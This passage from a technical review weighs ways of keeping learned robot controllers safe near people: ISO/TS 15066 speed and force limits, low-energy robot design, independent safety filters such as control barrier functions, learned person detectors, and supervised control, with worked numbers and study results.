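A clamped body part can't recoil, so the robot's full effective mass replaces μ and the lower force limit applies. The table compares the Panda with a robot whose effective mass is 64.5 kg, half the mass of Digit 5. The rule for effective mass was not written for humanoids, so the second column only illustrates the effect of extra mass.

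| Contact | Effective mass 5.5 kg | Effective mass 64.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 1.4 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.8 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 0.38 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

A free hand is so light that either robot pushes it aside, so the robot's mass hardly matters. The chest is heavier and recoils less, so the heavy robot has to move at less than half the speed of the light one. If the body part cannot move, the heavy robot has to move at less than a third of the light one's speed.

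The face has the strictest limits. For the Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate 150 mm/s for a brief blow and 100 mm/s if the head could be clamped. Both limits, and the Panda's limit for a clamped hand, are well below 250 mm/s. The 250 mm/s rule is reasonable for a trained worker with a finger on the switch, but it doesn't guarantee painless contact for everyone.

Results also depend on how the assessor reads the specification. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) permits a Universal Robots arm to hit a hand at 0.26 m/s and a KUKA arm at 0.32 m/s if the hand is not clamped, and at half those speeds if it is. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same two figures for unclamped impacts. These speeds match the formula only if the hand cannot recoil. With the specification's hand mass of 0.6 kg, the formula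 would allow the Universal Robots arm to move at about 1.3 m/s, five times as fast. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) sets out four interpretations just for fast impacts on a body part with no room to move. A speed that complies with the specification may therefore reflect the assessor's choices as much as the robot's safety.

### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers fixed each person in a test rig and increased the pressure at 29 points on the body until it began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it.

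The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers took them from a review of 180 publications and set them at the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from earlier literature, which supported a factor of at least two. The worked examples above use the doubled limits, so their results are estimates too.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary and set out to replace them with limits based on measurements. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For pinching, a hand-cranked device pressed on the body until the participant felt slight pain and pushed a switch that made the device recoil. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same point,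 usually 0.05 m/s faster each time but only 0.01 m/s faster on the head, until the participant reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

Early tests on arms and legs showed that pain begins at forces well below those that injure, which supports using pain as a cautious limit. But the doctors involved ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there could damage nerves with unpredictable results. The study also found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some workers better than others.

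Several other groups have measured pain thresholds. Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019). Han, Park and colleagues tested 40 healthy men at 29 points in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), measuring both the onset of pain and the most pain the men could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) measured the forces at which impacts begin to hurt. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites evidence that people with obesity have significantly lower pain thresholds.

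According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees have newer impact results and will consider them in the next revision. For now, engineers work with a measured pressure limit and an estimated force limit, both based on adults.

### Building robots with little energy

A cap on speed or force can come from a setting or from the robot's construction, and some settings are easy to remove. Trossen Robotics, which sells research arms, tells new users in *Teleoperation* to start with a software limit on the size of each movement. The limit can make the motion less smooth, and users can switch it off with one command once they feel confident. When testers measure contact forces, DGUV requires them to switch off such a limit or assume the worst case, unless the limit is a safety function.

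Torque limits restrict how hard the motors can turn the joints. Held and colleagues start a learned controller at a low limit and raise it as the robot breaks the safety rule less often. Suppose the accepted risk allows 1 newton-metre (N·m) for a robot that breaks the rule in every attempt. A robot that breaks it in half its attempts may use 2 N·m, and one that breaks it in a tenth may use 10 N·m. The method also allows for the chance that the next training update makes the robot less safe.

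This is a sensible way to train an arm around breakable objects, but it weakens the case for caps near people. Once the limit rises, safety depends on the measured failure rate of one controller. The method also treats damage as proportional to torque, but the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed.

Workspace limits keep the robot away from vulnerable parts of the body. DGUV recommends monitored position limits that keep the arm below head and neck height, and suggests moving large, fast motions away from sensitive areas. Payload caps help because a load adds its whole mass to the robot's effective mass. If the Panda carried a 5 kg part, its permitted speed for contact with a chest would fall from 0.8 to about 0.6 m/s. A part that heavy might be too much for a light arm anyway, and DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for work near people.

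Soft covers spread a blow over a larger area. Where pressure limits speed, doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed, according to Zanella and colleagues. The force limit still applies, because a padded robot can injure deeper tissue or knock someone over without marking the skin.

The surest way to enforce a cap is to build a robot without enough mass and power to exceed it. The 2025 standard classifies such robots as Class I, with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. That force is below every force limit in the standard, including the 65 N limit for the face. At the maximum mass and speed, the robot's kinetic energy is about 0.3 joules. Its safety functions need to meet only performance level b, instead of the level d required for stronger robots.

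Such a robot is also not very useful, since 50 N can hold up only about 5 kg. Cobot's robots push carts and sort parts, and the company's Brad Porter told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that it doesn't need to put much energy into the space around people. Developers who want a robot to move full bins all day can't keep the energy that low.

### Knives, hot pans and other things in the gripper

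OSHA warns that even a robot with a payload of only 3 kg can be part of a very dangerous application. The force limit for a clamped hand is 140 N, but applied through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm², that force produces a pressure of 1,400 N/cm², about seven times the limit for the back of the hand. To stay within the pressure limit, the robot could push with only about 20 N. There is no suitable limit for a blade. The smallest contact surface that Behrens and colleagues tested was a square with 14 mm sides and rounded edges, and ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot. A hot pan can burn someone however slowly or gently it touches them.

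The usual reply is that the limits were always meant to apply to a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. This is why the 2025 standard uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". An assessor can require a rounded gripper, restrict the robot to a list of harmless parts, and then measure the forces.

This works well for an arm that handles the same plastic housing every day, even if a learned controller moves it. It is much harder for a VLA that keeps getting new tasks. DGUV calls for contact forces to be inspected again whenever the program or parts change, and a general-purpose robot could change both several times an hour. The cap also doesn't ensure that the controller holds a tool properly. A robot may stay within every speed and force limit while it carries a knife with the blade pointing outwards, or drops a hammer above someone's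 foot.

Supporters can restrict the robot to approved objects, or give it a gripper that can't hold dangerous ones. They can also limit distance instead of force while the robot carries anything sharp or hot, so that it stops before a person comes within reach. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes earlier methods that switch between distance and force limits depending on how far away the person is. These measures would prevent many injuries, but they would remove some of the flexibility that made the learned controller attractive and would rule out handing a knife to someone.

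### Trapped hands

Of all types of contact, assessors are most likely to underestimate clamping. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but still uses the same formula, which assumes the trapped body part can recoil. For the Panda and a hand, this gives a permitted speed of 0.7 m/s, which drops to 0.22 m/s if the hand can't move. The gap is largest for the neck, hands and arms, and people put their hands near a robot more often than any other body part.

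DGUV's answer is to prevent clamping by design where possible and otherwise confine it to the arms and hands. Anyone who gets trapped must have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. With a scripted arm, an assessor can follow the path and find each place where a hand could be caught. A learned controller may take a different path each time, so every table edge and shelf within the arm's reach becomes a possible trap. The assessor can still apply the formula for clamped contact everywhere, but if the face is also within reach, the Panda is limited to 0.10 m/s, which makes many jobs too slow to be worth automating.

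### Falls

Motor limits don't cap the energy a robot gains from gravity when it falls. The force limit for a brief impact on the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules of energy stored in the flesh. By the earlier estimate, a falling Digit 5 releases around 1,010 joules, and less than 0.2% of that would be enough to reach the limit. The robot may also pin the person to the floor, in which case the lower clamping limits apply.

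Speed and separation monitoring doesn't prevent a fall either. Adding the robot's height to the separation distance to allow for a fall would increase the 1.1 m in the example to about 2.9 m for Digit 5, and two people could hardly pass it in a warehouse aisle. A wheeled base is a better way to reduce the risk of falling. The case for caps is good for light arms on stable bases but poor for heavy robots that have to balance.

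### Children and frail people

The limits were made for workers. The experiments tested adults, and the 2025 standard excludes consumer robots and service robots that deal with the public. A child's head may be at the height of an adult's chest, so a workspace limit that keeps the robot away from an adult's head can still let it hit a child's. Children also run, and at 3 m/s the separation needed in the example grows from 1.1 m to about 1.65 m. A frail person might fall and break a hip after a push that a factory worker would barely notice.

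Supporters can reasonably point out that limits based on pain leave some margin before injury, and that designers can choose stricter ones for homes and hospitals. But nobody has measured how much stricter those limits should be. Until someone does, a designer can use a Class I robot, plan for a running child and keep the arm below the height of the shortest person's head. These precautions would make the robot safe for most people but leave it able to do very little.

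A robot would not need the strictest limit all the time if it could recognise who was nearby, which part of the body was in its path and whether that part could be trapped. Zanella and colleagues calculate that such a robot could move more than ten times as fast in favourable cases. They say most industrial installations don't adjust their limits this way, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough. If such a system mistook a face for a forearm, it would let the robot move several times too fast.

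## The case for running learned control behind an independent safety layer

Caps on speed and force slow a robot down even when its next movement would be harmless. Supporters of an independent safety layer want to restrict only dangerous movements. In their view, an untrusted controller may run near people if a simpler, trusted one can always overrule it. Engineers then have to verify only the safety layer, and developers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety work.

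Developers can also train a learned controller to avoid unsafe actions, but so far this works only partly. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on simulated household tasks with rules against spilling, tipping and collisions. After extra training on demonstrations that followed the rules, the models still broke them in 21–42% of the runs in which they began to handle an object. Adding more of the same demonstrations did not solve the problem. These are not injury rates, since a spill counts as a violation, but they are far too high for the controller to serve as its own safeguard.

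### The Simplex design

Control engineers call the basic arrangement the Simplex design. It has an untrusted controller that does the task, a monitor, and a backup controller that does little except keep the robot safe. They work together many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a movement.
2. The monitor predicts where that movement would leave the robot, and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
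3. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the movement.
4. If it fails, the backup takes over, for instance by braking the arm.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. An arm that needs 15 cm to brake can no longer stop in time when it is 10 cm from someone's hand. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with a value V, which is negative when the robot will fail whatever it does next. In the basic version of the method, the backup takes over if the proposed action would bring V to zero or below.

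For a robot arm, the backup can be as simple as a brake, but it has to be independent of the learned controller. If the monitor and the controller use the same camera, a smear on the lens can cause errors in both, and if they share a computer, one crash can disable both.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup interrupts the task. Many developers prefer a safety filter that corrects the proposed movement and lets the robot carry on. A common type uses a control barrier function, which engineers set up as follows:

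1. They choose a safety measure h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that must stay 0.5 m from a person, h is the distance minus 0.5 m.
2. They limit how fast h may fall. Its rate of change must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but h may not fall any further once it reaches zero.
3. At every step, a small optimisation finds the permitted command u nearest to the learned controller's command u_L. It minimises (u − u_L)² subject to the condition on h.

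If the learned command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Suppose that the robot moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and that α is 2 per second. The distance d shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes:

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.5)

The table shows the result when the learned controller keeps asking for 1.5 m/s.

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
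|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot moving at the permitted speed loses about 86% of its remaining margin every second, so it keeps getting closer to the 0.5 m limit but never crosses it.

### When the person walks forward

The guarantee fails if the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The distance then shrinks at v + 1.6 m/s, but the filter still uses v alone. If they start 1.5 m apart and the robot moves at the permitted speed, the distance falls to 0.5 m after about 0.4 seconds. The robot has stopped by then, but the person walks into it 0.3 seconds later.

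Engineers can repair the rule by including the person's speed:

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.5) − 1.6

At 1.5 m, the robot may now approach at only 0.4 m/s. It has to stop at 1.3 m and back away if the person comes closer. At 0.5 m, it would have to retreat at 1.6 m/s, which an arm bolted to a bench or a robot backed against a wall can't do. No command then meets the condition, so the optimisation has no solution and the robot still needs a backup.

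A safety filter can realistically guarantee that the robot will have stopped before anyone can touch it, which is also the aim of speed and separation monitoring. No filter can guarantee a fixed distance between the robot and a person, because the person may keep walking toward it.

### Filters that look further ahead

A predictive filter looks further ahead than a control barrier function, which checks only whether h is falling too fast at this moment. The filter searches for a short plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still away from people. If there is no such plan, it chooses the action closest to the proposed one that has such a plan. The filter can therefore catch dangers that take a second or two to develop, but it needs a good model of the robot and must solve a larger problem at every step.

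A reachability-based filter calculates everywhere a person could reach in the next moments, given a maximum speed, the sensor's delay and the error in the measured position. It then compares that region with the space the robot would sweep through before stopping. In the earlier separation example, a hand could be anywhere within 64 cm of where it started by the time the robot stopped. The person will enter very little of that space, so the robot often slows down unnecessarily.

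Calculating in advance which states are safe can also take too much computing. The state of a seven-jointed arm has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 100 values per variable would have 10²⁸ cells. Researchers avoid this by checking only the movement the robot is about to make, or by training a neural network to estimate which states are safe.

### Braking without leaving the path

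A filter that steers a learned controller away from danger may also steer it into situations its training did not cover. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by only slowing the robot along its intended path. It turns each chunk of actions into a path and checks 1,000 times a second whether the robot could still brake safely on it. If the check fails, the robot follows the last braking movement that passed.

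The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm controlled by a small vision-language-action model (VLA) and by diffusion policies, learned controllers that generate movements by gradually refining random noise. The arm sorted blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a forkful of food into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

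Each setting had 30 trials. On average, the robot completed 79% of them without the filter and 80% with it. The robot never broke the safety condition with the filter, but without it, it did so at some point in every trial and 56% of the time. The 56% is the share of time the robot was moving too fast for a possible contact to be safe, even when the person stayed away and no contact followed.

The condition set strict limits on contact energy: 0.265 joules for a hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that could be trapped, and 0.001 joules for an eye. With the effective mass of 5.5 kg used earlier for a similar Franka arm, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.31, 0.07 and 0.02 m/s.

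On the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43% of trials with a control barrier function, compared with 80% with path-consistent braking. The barrier function often pushed the arm to places from which the learned controller could not recover. The difference was larger in simulation, where success rates averaged 4% with the barrier function and about 70% with braking.

This result is the best evidence that a safety layer doesn't have to ruin a learned controller's performance. The proof behind it assumes that the system knows the person's position to within a fixed error, that the person moves no faster than a set limit, and that stopping is safe. The last assumption is reasonable for an arm on a table but not for a robot that can fall.

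### Filtering a humanoid's joints

The worked example also assumed that a robot can change speed instantly. To follow that rule from 1.5 m away at 2 m/s, it would have to brake at 4 m/s², while a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s manages only 3.3 m/s². Acceleration-level filters account for this by limiting how the speed changes. For the same 0.5 m limit, a version of the rule in Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, would be:

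a ≤ 4h − 4v

Here a is the robot's acceleration towards the person. A robot approaching at 1 m/s may hold its speed when it is 1.5 m from the person, but it has to brake at 2 m/s² when it is 1 m away.

Muraccioli and colleagues used such rules to keep a robot from damaging itself. Their filter limits joint positions, joint speeds and motor torque, and keeps the robot's limbs from hitting each other. They tested it on a Unitree H1 humanoid with a learned walking program whose training already included some of these limits. Without the filter, the real robot broke a limit 10.04 times a second, mostly because the commanded torque was too high. With the better version of the filter, it broke a limit 0.80 times a second.

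In simulation, the filter removed every violation. One reason for the difference is that a filter relies on a model of the robot, and the manufacturer's model of the H1 was off by more than 8 kg. The researchers corrected the model by hand and added a program that estimates unexpected forces, but some error remained.

They also commanded fast walking in 200 simulated trials per controller. Without the filter, 84% of the runs ended when a joint exceeded its limit, and half ended within 2.6 seconds. With the filter, every joint stayed within its limits, but the robot fell in every run, after about 3 seconds. To a person standing beside the robot, a fall would matter much more than a joint exceeding its limit.

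### Training the controller with the filter switched on

A filter can also make a robot's behaviour worse. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid follow a reaching motion that passed too close to a basketball. A barrier function held the hand back. The learned controller, which had been trained without a filter, detected that the hand was behind its target and pushed it forward again. In five of ten trials, the robot thrashed so violently that an operator had to press the emergency stop.

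The researchers then retrained the controller with the filter switched on. They gave it a description of the nearest constraint and a record of the filter's recent corrections, and penalised it for proposing movements that needed correcting. After retraining, the robot completed all ten trials without an operator stopping it. It broke the distance limit 8% of the time, down from 47%.

With SONIC, another learned controller, the robot needed no emergency stops even before retraining. Retraining reduced the share of time it spent violating safety limits from 7.6% to 5.2%, but its movement error rose from about 5 cm to about 12 cm.

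These results weaken the claim that developers can freely change the learned controller without changing the safety layer. The robot's behaviour depends on both, so developers have to test them together after each update. A filter that leaves the robot over the limit 8% of the time is also not yet a safeguard for people. The limit included a buffer of about 4 cm around the ball, though, so not every violation involved contact.

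### Two switches on a wall

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a task where the robot must touch one object and stay away from the one next to it. A G1 robot with a tool on its wrist stood in front of two electrical switches that carried no current, and a person controlled its arms through a virtual-reality headset. The arm movements were not learned, but the filter would treat a learned controller's commands the same way.

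Before each set of trials, the researchers built a model of the scene from the robot's head camera. The filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the wrong switch. The remaining margin could shrink by at most 35% per control cycle, which is a stepwise form of the condition in the worked example. If the operator kept pushing at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for permission to continue.

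In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately steered towards the other one. The robot operated the target in ten rounds and never operated the wrong switch. In the other two rounds, the tool could not properly reach the target. The smallest measured gap was 49.04 mm, which broke the limit by less than a millimetre, probably because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands.

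In one round, the arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator asked for a manual return. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch, and the software could no longer calculate the constraints. Freezing was harmless in front of a wall, but it would be harmful if the arm had someone's hand pinned against the cabinet.

### Finding the people

A safety filter needs the positions of whatever the robot must avoid. In the basketball trials, motion-capture cameras tracked the ball and the robot. In the switch trials, nothing moved except the robot. Warehouse workers don't wear markers, and no fixed map shows where they will stand, so the robot has to find them with its own sensors. A sensing error defeats the safety layer. If the distance reading is 0.5 m too high, the filter in the worked example lets the robot move at up to 1 m/s when it should stop.

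According to techAU, Agility Robotics' Digit 5 uses AI and several sensors to detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers the robot's response if someone gets too close. The robot can walk around the person, stop or sit down, and it signals its movements with lights and sounds. In TecnoAndroid, Velagapudi describes this as a graded response that depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. A robot that simply switched off whenever someone came close would have to be restarted each time.

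Sitting down lowers the robot's body before anyone is underneath it, but it takes time. If it took two seconds, the robot would have to start while a person walking towards it was still 3.2 m away.

The separate controller can't respond to a person the detector misses. Business Wire reports that the PL d controller on the earlier Digit was a safety PLC, an industrial computer built for safety functions. Digit 5 adds NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which Velagapudi says is part of the safety case that Agility is still building. Claims Journal reports that a "software-based safety control mechanism" drives the response. Agility hasn't yet shown that the whole chain, from the camera to the robot sitting down, is reliable enough to replace a fence.

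### Gemini Robotics and the ASIMOV tests

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's planning model stopped a humanoid for someone nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They say the model outperformed its previous version and other leading models on two tests, one of human proximity and one of following safety instructions.

When tested on finding a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. The test measured task timing rather than person detection, but the same delay in noticing a person would let someone at walking pace come 1.5 m closer.

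Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe a broader set of tests from Google DeepMind called ASIMOV-2.0. They based its scenarios on US hospital injury reports and on the physical limits of robots. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, in which the model has to judge the likely injury and whether a proposed action would help
- 287 generated videos, in which it has to recognise a danger and give the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury
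- 164 images paired with a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", in which it has to point only to objects that respect the limit

The researchers tested the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in over 90% of the written scenarios. On the videos, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude's 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment to intervene in 56% of the videos. When pointing to objects, the models violated the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

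Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The tests are still useful because they cover dangers that a distance filter ignores, such as a robot handing hot coffee to a child. A planning model that recognises such dangers could prevent accidents that no barrier function would.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as the trusted part of a system. It warned that person detection in version 1.5 was not safety-rated. Its card for the newer model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), goes further and forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere that a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover.

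### Can a learned detector be the trusted part?

The best argument for a learned detector is that simple sensors, such as laser scanners, can detect that something is there but not whether it is a person or a pallet. If Digit stopped for everything within a metre, it could never pick up a bin. A robot that has to approach objects and keep away from people must tell them apart, and learned programs are the best tools for this. NVIDIA, which sells the computer and safety software that Agility is using to detect people, calls AI-driven safety "the key".

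A detector is also easier to test than a general-purpose controller. Its only task is to find people, so testers can show it recorded scenes and count how many people it misses. Its developers can set it to raise too many alarms instead of too few, though the robot will then sometimes stop needlessly.

Opponents reply that even a very good detector may miss too often. If people approach a robot 20 times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it would miss someone about once every 500 hours. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate 2,000 times lower, so the detector could miss no more than one approach in 20 million. Not every miss would lead to an injury, but a safety function has to meet its grade without counting on that.

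A second detector could close the gap if its errors were unrelated to the first's. If each missed one approach in 10,000, both would then miss the same person only once in 100 million approaches. But the errors are often related. The same low sun can blind two cameras, and two programs trained on similar pictures may both overlook a worker crouching behind a box. Velagapudi told TecnoAndroid that Digit 5 uses a few different types of vision-based sensors. This should help, but smoke or dust might still affect several of them at once.

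Researchers have also used learning to build the monitor and backup, with encouraging but limited results. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. A four-legged robot with this filter then played a touchdown game against a person. It avoided falling, leaving the field and causing a collision in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. This was a hard test, because the person was trying to beat the robot and their average peak speed was over 2 m/s. But the filter failed in the other three rounds, even though trackers on the person and the robot supplied their positions.

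Statistical calibration can bound some errors of a learned monitor. In AnySafe, a user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, and calibration sets how similar a situation must be to that image to count as a failure. The resulting guarantee covers recognizing failures like those in the calibration data. It doesn't cover the learned value V, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid those failures. AnySafe assumes that errors in V are small.

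A reasonable compromise is to use learned detection for early responses, such as slowing down or walking around someone, and a safety-rated sensor without machine learning for the final stop. This suits an arm on a fixed base, where a scanner can guard the edge of the work area and a brake is a dependable backup. For such arms, the case for an independent layer is therefore strong even if the controller is unreliable.

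The case for an independent safety layer is much weaker for a humanoid that walks among people and shelves. It probably needs a learned detector to find the people, and its backup controller, which has to keep it balanced, is often learned too. The safety layer can't be trusted until engineers can show how often these parts fail.

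## The case for supervised control

An independent safety layer can block a dangerous movement, but it can't determine whether a robot should be attempting a task at all. Supporters of supervised control leave that decision to a person. They think someone should operate or watch a robot near people until it has worked reliably enough under supervision to be given more autonomy.

Learned controllers still fail often enough to make supervised control attractive. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports results that Figure published in September 2026 for Helix 2.5, a later version of its controller. Robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials. Many of the other 44% might have succeeded if a person had been able to take over.

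### From driving to watching

The table lists several forms of supervised control, from the least freedom for the robot to the most. The last column describes common designs, but developers can choose others.

| Form | What the person decides | What the software decides | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Where the robot goes and how its hands move | How to turn those commands into joint movements, and how to balance | The robot gets no new commands, so it has to stop safely by itself |
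| Shared control | The goal and the rough movement | Corrections, such as lining up the gripper | The robot stops, or the software finishes a simple movement |
| Approval of each task | Which tasks may start | How to carry them out | Nothing new starts, and the current task stops or runs to its end |
| Autonomy with takeover | When to step in | Everything else | The robot carries on with nobody able to correct it, unless developers have programmed it to stop |
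| One person watching several robots | Which robot to help first | Everything on the other robots | Several robots may lose their supervisor at once |

In direct teleoperation, a headset, body sensors or a wearable frame measures the operator's movements. Software converts these movements to suit the robot's body and sends them over a network (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023, *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*). Long distances and poor networks can delay or lose the data. If the picture reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s is 15 cm past where the operator sees it.

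A humanoid still has to keep its balance when it loses its connection completely. Neura Robotics' humanoid fell backwards on stage at the Computex trade fair in June 2026. Inc. Russia reported that Qualcomm, whose equipment the robot was carrying, blamed a lost connection that triggered a safe-fall mode.

Shared control combines the operator's command with one from the software. A simple version takes a weighted average:

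u = a × u_operator + (1 − a) × u_software

Here u is the command that reaches the robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1, with 1 giving the operator full control. Averaging the operator's and the software's commands can produce a movement that neither of them commanded. Suppose the robot is walking toward someone, and the operator steers left at 0.3 m/s while the software steers right at 0.3 m/s. With a = 0.5, the sideways commands cancel out and the robot walks straight into the person. It is safer to let the operator steer and have the software only block dangerous commands, as Liu and colleagues did in the trials with two switches.

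When a person approves each task, they check a description such as "put the cup away" before the robot starts. This can prevent unsuitable tasks, but it doesn't cover the robot's movements, such as reaching across a child to get the cup.

A teleoperated robot stops receiving commands when its link fails, but an autonomous robot can keep acting with no supervisor able to take over. Developers can guard against this by having the supervisor's station send the robot a regular signal and making the robot stop when the signal ceases. If the signal arrives ten times a second and the robot stops after missing three, a robot walking at 1 m/s travels about 30 cm before it begins to brake. This safeguard doesn't help if the link works but the supervisor notices trouble too late.

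### How corrections become training data

Supervision also produces the data that developers need to reduce it. The usual cycle has four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task under its learned controller while a person watches.
2. The person sees a mistake coming, takes over and steers the robot back on course.
3. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands.
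4. Developers retrain the controller on these recordings, and the robot tries again.

Corrections teach a controller how to recover from mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations seldom show. A skilled demonstrator rarely lets the gripper drift 3 cm to one side of a cup, so a controller trained only on demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from there. Once it makes that mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make another.

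In imitation learning, small errors can add up. Suppose a controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations like its training data, and a task has T steps. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to ε × T². If the controller is trained on the situations it gets into itself, the number can grow in proportion to only ε × T. For a task of 200 steps and an ε of 0.1%, ε × T² is 40 and ε × T is 0.2. Real tasks are seldom as bad as the worst case, but this difference explains why a few corrections in those situations can help as much as many extra demonstrations.

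Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on real robot arms in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The tasks included pushing a memory module into a computer's motherboard and flipping an object in a pan. A person gave demonstrations, then watched the robot practise and took over when it got stuck. The training program learned from the corrections and the robot's own attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. The person needed to step in less often as training went on.

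Trial and error and the corrections both contributed to this result, and the tasks tested skill at a bench, not behaviour around people. Corrections also capture only the mistakes that a supervisor notices and acts on. If a robot passes 2 cm from someone's hand and nobody intervenes, some training methods will treat the movement as acceptable.

Companies have begun to sell this cycle as a service. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says a human operator controls its wheeled humanoid AIR at the start of every job, and the robot learns from the recordings until it can do the task itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays on hand for anything unfamiliar. The company reports 98% reliability for an earlier two-armed machine that handled cables, where a customer's goal was 90%. If that means 98% of attempts succeeded, a machine that handled two cables a minute would still need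 help about every 25 minutes.

### AutoRT

The best-documented early fleet under mixed control belonged to Google DeepMind. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how 53 robots attempted about 77,000 tasks over seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 running at once at peak times. Most had one arm on a wheeled base. People could walk freely around the offices, kitchens and cafeterias where the robots worked.

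AutoRT chose the robots' tasks as follows:

1. A robot drove to a place with objects it might handle, staying within a set boundary.
2. A model trained on images and text described the scene and listed the objects.
3. A language model proposed tasks.
4. A second request to a language model assigned each task to a teleoperator, a scripted picking program or RT-2, the early VLA, or rejected it.
5. The robot attempted one of the remaining tasks, chosen at random.

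The researchers gave the language model a list of rules they called a robot constitution. Its first part adapts the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In their version, a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself unless this would injure someone, and must obey people unless this conflicts with the other two rules. Asimov put obedience before self-protection, but the researchers swapped them because they thought people were more likely to endanger these robots than the other way round. They also dropped Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction, because the robots could do little to prevent harm.

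The other rules were more practical. Robots were not to attempt tasks involving people or animals, touch sharp or electrical objects, lift anything heavier than a book, or try tasks that needed two arms.

These rules helped but were not reliable. The researchers checked 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or impossible. The language model rejected 17 of them. The other 14 were all proposed to teleoperators, who turned them down. A harder test used staged scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, only 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the rules at both stages, the figure rose to 83%, so about one accepted task in six was still unsuitable.

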